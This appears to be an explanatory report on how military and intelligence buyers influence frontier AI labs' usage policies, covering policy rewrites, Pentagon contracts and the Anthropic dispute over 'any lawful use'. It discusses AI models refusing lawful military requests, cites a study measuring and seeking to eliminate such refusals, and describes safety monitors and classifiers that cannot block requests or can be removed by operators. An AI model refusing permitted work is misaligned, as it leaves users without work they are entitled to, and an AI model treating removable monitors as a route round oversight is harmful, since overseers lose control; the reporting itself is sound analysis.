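# How defense and intelligence customers affect the usage policies of frontier AI models

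## Usage policies and the agencies that buy AI models for defense

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build these models and sell access to the public, businesses and governments. Each company has a usage policy, a set of written rules on what customers may do with its models. A use restriction is a rule against using a model for a particular purpose, such as mass surveillance of Americans. Most customers accept the policy as written, but defense and intelligence agencies negotiate. Since 2024 the companies have loosened their rules on military work and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The department has also excluded one supplier, Anthropic, which would not drop two use restrictions.

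People disagree about whether pressure from military customers will lead AI companies to loosen their rules, make their models more dependable, or both. At least four mechanisms can limit what a model does for a customer, and different people control them, so the debate is hard to follow when these mechanisms are treated as a single set of rules.

### Four layers that can stop a request

Suppose an analyst gives a model a list of enemy positions and asks for help deciding which to strike first. The model may be trained to refuse, monitoring software running alongside it may block the request, or the written usage policy or the customer's contract may prohibit it.

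Developers train models to refuse certain requests. When asked to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, consumer ChatGPT replies that it cannot provide such a scheme, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). To gauge how common such refusals are, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 realistic military questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 percent of the questions and GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 percent outright.

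A soldier doing ordinary work would see much lower refusal rates than these, because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. The team also works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells its own military models. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42 percent of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 83 percent with it on, so a single model's refusal rate can depend on its settings.

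Only the developer controls a model's trained behavior, and it may lose that control after delivery. Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion produced the most detailed public description of how its model, Claude, runs on military systems. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is in place. Changing the model's behavior requires training a replacement. A customer that encounters false refusals (refusals of requests that are lawful and legitimate for that user) therefore has a reason to ask for a different model. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered such refusals in 2025, when it was using commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

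The second layer is monitoring software that scores, flags or blocks the model's inputs and outputs. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8 percent of the veterans' questions, probably because a filter of this kind blocked the response. The team counted blanks separately from refusals because an operator can remove a filter much more easily than anyone can retrain a model.

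Who runs the monitoring depends on the deployment. On commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The district court found that on Claude Gov, a program records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything, so the analyst's request would always get past it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that for its classified work it deploys only through the cloud, runs and updates the classifiers itself (programs that sort acceptable from unacceptable activity), and keeps full discretion over its safety systems. Under that arrangement, the second layer could in principle stop the request. But OpenAI published that account to defend a contested deal it had reached the day before, and outsiders have little to check it against. The papers behind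 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) include a contract amendment from the day of the deal, but the government blacked out its whole section on system oversight.

The written policy binds people and does not change the model's outputs. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* current in November 2026 forbids customers to develop or operate software for weapons functions, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement," and also prohibits battlefield management. An ordinary subscriber who got Claude to produce a strike plan would almost certainly have broken these rules, even though the model had answered. Under the same policy, a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation. Anthropic's staff can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a violator, but only if they notice the violation, and on military systems they cannot directly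 see what users do. A court called the policy for defense work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

The contract is the one layer that the customer also writes. Anthropic's public policy allows for agreements that tailor use restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. The practice dates to 2024, when Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis under exceptions to its policy. By January 2026 the policy for the Defense Department's platforms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As written, neither ban covers a strike plan that a human commander reviews and orders. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes," with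 limits that refer back to existing law and department policy. Google's contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Under terms like these, the analyst's request is allowed if the strike is lawful. The model may still refuse, because signing a contract does not change its training.

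The companies have argued over which layer matters most. OpenAI accused other labs of cutting back their technical guardrails and relying on usage policies instead, and presented its own monitoring as better protection. Anthropic had very little monitoring on Claude Gov and lost its place as a Defense Department supplier over two written restrictions. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a company has "kept its red lines" unless they know which layer those lines are in.

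### The buyers

The Defense Department's central office for AI was originally called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). A month later the department placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Emil Michael, who holds that post, conducted the negotiations with Anthropic. On November 13, 2026 the office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office (official release reprinted in Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Most of the contracts and court papers predate the change and use the old name.

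The department buys AI models for a very large number of users. GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Intelligence agencies are a partly separate market with their own terms. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions coincided with the listing of two Claude models in an Amazon marketplace for the US intelligence community. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov a year later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use it for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and planning. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Defense Department excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. Restrictions on surveillance presumably matter more to these buyers than restrictions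 on weapons.

Integrators are contractors that work between the agencies and the labs, building another company's model into a military system. The best known is Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes Maven as the Defense Department's flagship AI platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* lists Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and autonomous systems, among the firms whose share of defense revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors.

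Integrators make it harder to tell who has promised what to whom. Anthropic supplies its model to the department or to a prime contractor, and the parties that agreed to the usage policy for defense work were the "platform partners". An analyst using such a platform may work under a restriction that two companies agreed on between themselves.

Much of this work happens on classified networks. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies would deploy AI on levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*).

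The 2025 awards were prototype agreements, which fall outside standard federal procurement rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. The Intercept reviewed over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, and found that the department could give the companies test datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies would provide their best models, reports on how those models perform, and forecasts of the risks from future models. One stated aim was the "iterative refinement" of frontier models for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The prototypes later became the basis of the tools on classified networks. A buyer that shows a developer which tasks matter can influence a model well before anyone drafts a clause about its use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute,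 a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to the risk forecasts in particular. She told The Intercept that companies reporting on the dangers of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

### Two predictions about what these buyers reward

One prediction is that defense buyers will pay for capability and press for fewer restrictions, because a military that uses last year's model may face an opponent that uses this year's, and because a use restriction gives a supplier a say in operations that commanders are responsible for. The clearest statement of this position is the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the newest models reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also wrote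 that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

The rival prediction is that a military will insist on more reliability than consumers do, because a mistake about a target can kill the wrong people, while a chatbot's mistake usually wastes some of a consumer's time or money. Reliability here means a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Military procedure also supports this prediction, since it includes a formal process of test and evaluation to check that a system works, is secure and suits its mission. OpenAI's contract cites a department directive that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to pass rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. The district court found that cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before approving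 it for operations, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the testing.

Hegseth's memorandum, however, fits poorly with this second view. It lists test and evaluation among the processes from which the department must remove "blockers," and it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risks from models that do not behave quite as intended. The staffing of the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI also fits poorly with this view. The office had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

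The predictions are compatible because one concerns permission and the other reliability. A company can quickly grant a customer permission by signing an agreement, but reliability has to be built and then measured. A model may be permitted to do a task it does badly, or forbidden by its maker from doing one it does very well. So a buyer can consistently demand permission for every lawful use and then refuse to field the model until it passes hard tests. A military that trusts its own testing has an extra reason to resent a supplier's restrictions, since it believes it should decide whether a model is fit for use. A buyer could just as easily accept the permission and skimp on the tests.

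Anthropic's dispute with the department shows how a model's permitted uses can become tied to its reliability. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that the contract should therefore forbid it. On this view, a use is permitted once the model is reliable enough, and the seller decides when that is. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had already reported that Anthropic planned to allow more national security uses as models became more reliable. Hegseth, by an account that the government did not dispute in court, called the company's concerns "understandable" but would not let a vendor hold a veto. The two men disagreed less about how good the model was than about who should decide when it was good enough. Surveillance fits this pattern less well, because part of Anthropic's objection was that existing law had not foreseen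 what AI makes possible, and a more reliable model would only add to that concern.

Refusals are the hardest case to classify. When a model refuses an officer's lawful request, it fails to perform as required, which is a reliability problem for the officer. The developer may see the same refusal as a safeguard that worked. A demand for fewer refusals is therefore consistent with both predictions, and one cannot use it to choose between them without knowing which requests the customer had in mind.

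Other evidence discriminates better. These findings would count for the first prediction:

- purchasing criteria that rank models by how new or capable they are, or by the absence of restrictions;
- contract terms that remove restrictions the company applies to everyone else;
- business that goes to suppliers who accept such terms and away from those who do not.

The second prediction needs a different kind of support:

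- contracts or acceptance tests with stated limits on error;
- a model that the military delayed or rejected because it made mistakes;
- testing staff and budgets that grow along with deployment;
- developers who changed how a model behaves because of military test results.

Some apparent evidence for reliability is really about security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT won approval for unclassified military work in August 2026 only after months of security testing. The department made a supplier wait, but a system can be secure against intruders and still give wrong answers. Praise from users is also hard to interpret. Michael told reporters that people on Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off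 Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Speed is a matter of capability, but users may have preferred ChatGPT because it was more accurate or merely because it was more willing to do what they asked.

The second prediction also compares military users with consumers, and here too military users do not always get the more capable product. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not yet run agents or work inside an inbox. The official said the department meant to move past this stage.

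## How the labs rewrote their rules on military use

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (which makes the downloadable Llama models) all had published rules against some or all military uses of their AI. By February 2025, all four had changed their rules to accommodate defense customers. OpenAI and Google deleted prohibitions, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs for the general public and exempted selected government users. These changes affect which uses are permitted, not how reliable the models are, so they bear on the prediction that defense buyers press for fewer restrictions, though it is less clear that buyers pressed for these changes.

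### Two deletions

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The replacement barred users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce that it had removed "military and warfare"; The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* revealed the deletion. The new text was slightly broader on weapons because it named use as well as development. But the old phrase had also excluded military work that didn't involve developing or using weapons, from procurement paperwork to intelligence analysis.

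Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support a military's operational infrastructure as long as no weapon was directly involved. She thought this distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

OpenAI said at first that it wanted the page to be "clearer" and "more readable." Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that everyday users could now build their own GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT) and that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp. The rest of the rewrite fits this account. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that the company sorted its prohibitions into three lists, added rules for developers and for its GPT store, and rephrased the older restrictions with more examples. The changelog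 in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also describes the January 2024 update as a clarification and does not mention the military.

Felix wrote in a later email that OpenAI had also changed the policy because it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In a statement carried by Army Technology, the company said the tools would help secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it was unclear whether the old policy, which used the word "military," had allowed such work.

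That is a fair complaint about the old rule, but it does not explain why OpenAI dropped the ban instead of adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity, which would have settled the DARPA question. Felix also declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, although the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. The old ban may have been weak in practice. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some US military personnel seem to have been using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork by the time OpenAI removed it.

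Google's restriction had a different origin, in a staff revolt. The company had developed AI that analyzed drone footage for the US military under Project Maven, the program whose name Palantir's Maven Smart System still carries. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. In June Google published a set of AI principles with a list of four applications that it would not pursue:

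- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else meant or used mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was always narrower than OpenAI's old ban. The same document included a commitment to keep working with governments and militaries on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

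On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. *Responsible AI*, the post by James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introducing the new principles, did not mention the removal. It said that Google's work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that the company would weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks." Two of the four old commitments therefore survived in some form. Google did not replace the specific limits on weapons and surveillance, which matter most to defense and intelligence agencies.

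In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three US senators asked Google to explain the post. They complained that it offered no guidelines on what Google would or would not build, and asked whether the company was developing anything that could count as a weapon. The post's explanation was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership," in which it said democracies should lead.

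### Exceptions for chosen customers

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not allow any customer to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons," prohibited battlefield management, and made no exception for governments. The version that took effect on June 6, 2024 kept both prohibitions but added a clause letting the company tailor restrictions to a government customer. The clause applies only if the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment," so Anthropic decided how far each exception went.

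The first exceptions were modest. Anthropic allowed selected agencies to analyze foreign intelligence where the law authorized it, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of coming military action early enough for diplomacy. Its bans on disinformation, weapons design and use, censorship, and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of the company's own risk scale.

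Anthropic's public policy of June 2024 dropped one verb, "utilize," from its weapons ban, which still forbade customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons. The company's announcement listed weapons use among the things still prohibited, so the omission looks more like loose drafting than a new permission.

The exceptions grew after the agencies became customers, and by January 2026 the Defense Department's exceptions included offensive cyber operations. The public could not have seen this by comparing versions of the usage policy, because only the clause is public and the exceptions are in contracts.

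Meta's exception is even less visible in its rules. Its 2024 policy for Llama 3 forbade "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and activities under US arms-export regulations. On November 4, 2024, the company nonetheless opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which seems clearly military. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, repeats the ban on military use, and Meta invites government agencies and their partners in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* to request permission for prohibited uses case by case.

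Meta could hardly have enforced the ban, since it cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own machines. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* describes how Chinese researchers, reportedly with close ties to the People's Liberation Army, built a military chatbot on the older Llama 2 without permission. The ban arguably restrained only organizations that check license terms before they build something, such as American defense contractors.

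### What the companies then agreed to build

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon partnered to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. According to the press release carried in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), Claude would run inside Palantir's AI platform and process large amounts of complex data. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that the system was accredited for secret data. The companies also promised that Claude would speed up document review and help officials make better-informed decisions under time pressure, while officials kept the authority to decide.

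On December 4, 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on drone defense. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to train OpenAI models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, so that a combined system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time."

This deal tested the rule OpenAI had kept. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had said its policies forbade using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Its examples of suitable national security work were scientific research, logistics, translation, and the study and reduction of civilian harm. Read literally, a ban on destroying property rules out helping to bring down a drone. OpenAI evidently read it differently, and could defend that reading by pointing to the deal's stated aim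 of protecting US and allied personnel. In January, Suchman had expected something close to this.

The Defense Department then made its own awards, announcing OpenAI's on June 16, 2025, and those of Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. xAI introduced a line of government products the same day (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put the department's initial commitment to OpenAI at $1.9 million out of a possible $200 million. Even the full amount was small compared with OpenAI's revenue.

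OpenAI and the department described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) described its award as a pilot to improve administrative operations, such as health care for service members and their families, the handling of acquisition data, and cyber defense. According to GovCon Wire, the department described the work as prototypes for national security challenges in "warfighting and enterprise areas."

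The contract papers released in 2026 are closer to the department's version. The Intercept found that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and warfighting. The CDAO particularly wanted agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with limited supervision. Anthropic said it would develop working prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data.

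A good deal of what the companies promised was advice. They agreed to comment on the department's strategy for adopting AI, to give seminars, and to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google was to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI. Later amendments added further products, whose descriptions the government blacked out. An amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. (The papers also contain a request for models that rarely refuse, which OpenAI and the department say was never part of the final contract.)

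Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the labs claim to maintain, because companies that advertised firm red lines on autonomous weapons had already signed contracts covering "autonomous systems." The contracts list autonomous systems among the areas where the department hoped to see models refined. But the term can also describe a supply drone or a network defense tool, so the phrase alone does not show that anyone agreed to build a weapon.

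The 2025 awards did not require the companies to give up their usage policies. OpenAI said every use had to comply with its own rules, which Breaking Defense noted still banned weapons. Anthropic kept its restrictions and still received a contract with the same ceiling as its rivals'. The department began to insist on "any lawful use" only in 2026.

### Which came first

The dates are easier to compare side by side.

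| Date | Company | Change in the rules | Deal or partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Drops "military and warfare," keeps a weapons ban | DARPA cybersecurity work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Adds exceptions for government customers | Claude enters Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | Exempts US defense users, keeps the written ban | 14 partner companies |
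| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | | Palantir and Amazon |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI | | Anduril |
| February 4, 2025 | Google | Removes its weapons and surveillance pledge | |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI | | Prototype agreement, up to $200 million |
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | | Prototype agreements, up to $200 million each |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI | | Agreement for classified networks |
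| July 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes new national security principles | |

OpenAI changed its rule 11 months before the Anduril partnership and 17 months before its Defense Department award, but at the same time as the DARPA work or slightly after it began. Google's deletion came five months before its award. At Anthropic and Meta, the exception and the new access came together, as expected when the exception makes the access possible.

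The 2025 awards cannot have persuaded the companies to loosen their rules, because the rules had already changed. But the companies may have changed them in the hope of winning military business, since a company that wants to sell to a military has good reason to remove an embarrassing clause first. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that OpenAI was actively seeking that business by October 2024.

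The Defense Department had made its interest public before OpenAI's change. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI (Washington Times, 2024). But in November 2023 she also told reporters that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to satisfy the government's ethical principles for AI. She did not complain about the companies' usage policies in those remarks.

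Google's old pledge may not have prevented it from accepting the 2025 award. The pledge covered technology whose principal purpose is to injure people, and a general-purpose model that summarizes intelligence reports has no such purpose. Google may have wanted freedom for later projects, or an end to arguments with its staff about which projects the pledge allowed.

Rivalry with China is the explanation closest to the companies' own. Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models and that American ones should set the world's standard. OpenAI and Google wrote more generally about democracies taking the lead. Rivalry probably was part of the reason, especially for Meta, which already gave Llama away and announced no payment from the government. But Meta's motive was mixed. In *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024)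 saw the announcement as a move in the dispute over whether companies should release powerful models openly. Rivalry explains the timing less well, since it was an old concern by 2024. It is also hard to separate from the Defense Department's influence as a buyer, because competition with China is a large part of why the department wants these models.

The companies may have copied one another. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights." Google's version four months later was "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights." Either Google borrowed the wording or both companies used phrases common in Washington. Imitation is most plausible for Google, which moved last, after its three competitors had all allowed military use. It is a poor explanation for the moves in late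 2024. Meta's announcement and Anthropic's partnership came three days apart, and a three-way agreement on classified systems usually takes longer than that to negotiate.

The three announcements more likely had a common cause. All came within six weeks of the national security memorandum on AI that the White House issued on October 24, 2024. OpenAI welcomed the memorandum the same day and described a review process for security work that it had been developing for several months. The companies may have been preparing for a market they expected the government to open.

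Politics may also explain Google's timing. The company dropped its pledge weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025). The other three labs had changed their rules under the previous administration, so a change of president cannot explain all four decisions.

Staff attitudes are the hardest factor to assess. In 2018, employees showed that they could force a restriction on an unwilling management. By January 2024, according to The Washington Times, many people in the AI industry were eager to work with the American military. If so, the pressure that had produced Google's pledge had weakened. But the newspaper gave only an impression of the industry's mood, and the senators' letter refers to concerns among current and former Google employees after the reversal. Outsiders could not tell from the outcome whether staff had changed their minds or whether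 enough of them still objected but management had stopped fearing resignations.

A wish for clearer rules explains part of OpenAI's change but almost none of Google's, since Google replaced specific prohibitions with a general promise to weigh benefits and risks.

The companies' statements about the changes are better evidence of customer influence than the timing. Anthropic wrote that it was adapting its agreements to the "missions, and legal authorities" of governments. OpenAI's spokesperson linked the deletion to a Defense Department agency by name. These statements show that the companies had defense customers in mind when they changed their rules, but not whether an agency asked for the changes or the companies volunteered them. Comparing dates cannot settle that question either. Settling it would require correspondence between the companies and the agencies, or policy drafts with the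 reasons for each edit.

The dates of policy edits have another weakness as evidence, because a company can permit more uses without changing the text. In early 2026 OpenAI was part of a team competing in a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. The company said this was consistent with its usage policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Someone who tracked OpenAI's loosening only through its policy edits would miss both this project and the Anduril partnership.

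OpenAI later brought its written rules closer to its practice. It published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) on July 8, more than four months after signing its agreement for classified networks. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI declined to draw a line between offensive and defensive operations and wrote that it does not rule out all uses related to targeting, though some need closer scrutiny. It attributed the change in its approach to developments in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment, and did not list its customers among the causes. OpenAI may have adjusted its principles to fit work it had already agreed to do, or it may have learned from that work where its earlier distinctions failed.

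## The "any lawful use" contract term

The suppliers that received Defense Department awards in 2025 kept their own usage policies. Hegseth moved to end that practice in the Department of War strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism," he called for models free of usage policy limits on lawful military work. He also ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8.

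An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, so the law replaces the supplier's own list of forbidden purposes. Hegseth did not provide a template clause, define "lawful", or name anyone to settle disputes about it, which presumably leaves the first decision to the department's own lawyers. Defense One (2026) took the order to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. On that reading, a supplier could not use the contract to set tighter rules for AI than for other military equipment.

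In the same paragraph, Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to keep out models with ideological "tuning." That order concerns how a model answers, while the lawful-use order, on its face, concerns only what the customer may do with the model.

### The talks with Anthropic

The department had made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth made it policy for everyone. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its terms for defense work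 from the start. The department had not previously treated these bans as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a claim to a right to approve operations. In his later memorandum justifying the company's exclusion, he accused it of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

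Michael also objected to exceptions on practical grounds. He has said that when officials raised scenarios such as missile defense and drone swarms, Anthropic sometimes offered an exception for the case at hand. "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, he complained, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Planners who build a system around a model do need to know early what the model may be used for, and they can't know that if permissions are granted one at a time.

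Amodei detailed his proposed guardrails in a January 15 email. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles," according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law does permit domestic surveillance, and that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines."

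The most detailed public account of the drafts is *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, who relied partly on private sources. It calls for some caution, because he also wrote that monitoring software on Claude Gov could refuse requests, which the court later found to be wrong. In his account, the department offered to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system, but only "as appropriate." Anthropic's lawyers saw those words as a loophole, because the promise would lapse if the department decided that an override was inappropriate, for instance because an enemy might use it.

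Late in the talks, thezvi reports, Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as long as Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans. The department, according to thezvi, was willing to give up most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. Michael's remarks make this account plausible. He told Pirate Wires that the two restrictions were "red herrings," but he also complained that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a mass scale, then object when he wants to do the same. If thezvi is right, the dispute had narrowed by the end to one kind of data analysis that is mostly legal today.

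Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had turned down what the department called its "best and final" offer. On the afternoon of February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

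Hegseth's formal designation was dated March 3, but on the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei then publicly described the conversations as productive, and that Michael posted that there was no active negotiation. Michael's email is hard to reconcile with a principle that no supplier may keep any restriction. Either Anthropic was about to give up its two bans, for which there is no evidence in the record, or the department was considering wording that kept part of them.

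### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI negotiated its agreement between Wednesday, February 25 and Friday, February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed," as The Intercept reported, and announced amendments the following Monday. The full contract is not public, but OpenAI has released its main clauses, which thezvi reproduces. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to these limits:

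| OpenAI's stated limit | Effect |
|---|---|
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Restates existing rules, some of which the department can change |
| No other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules | Restates existing rules |
| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other named authorities | Restates existing law |
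| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | Restates existing law |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data (March amendment) | Probably goes beyond existing law, depending on definitions |
| No use by the department's intelligence agencies (March amendment) | Binds until the parties sign a new agreement |
| Deployment only in the cloud | Binds, but limits where the model runs, not its purpose |
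| OpenAI runs its own safety systems | Could bind, if those systems may block lawful requests |

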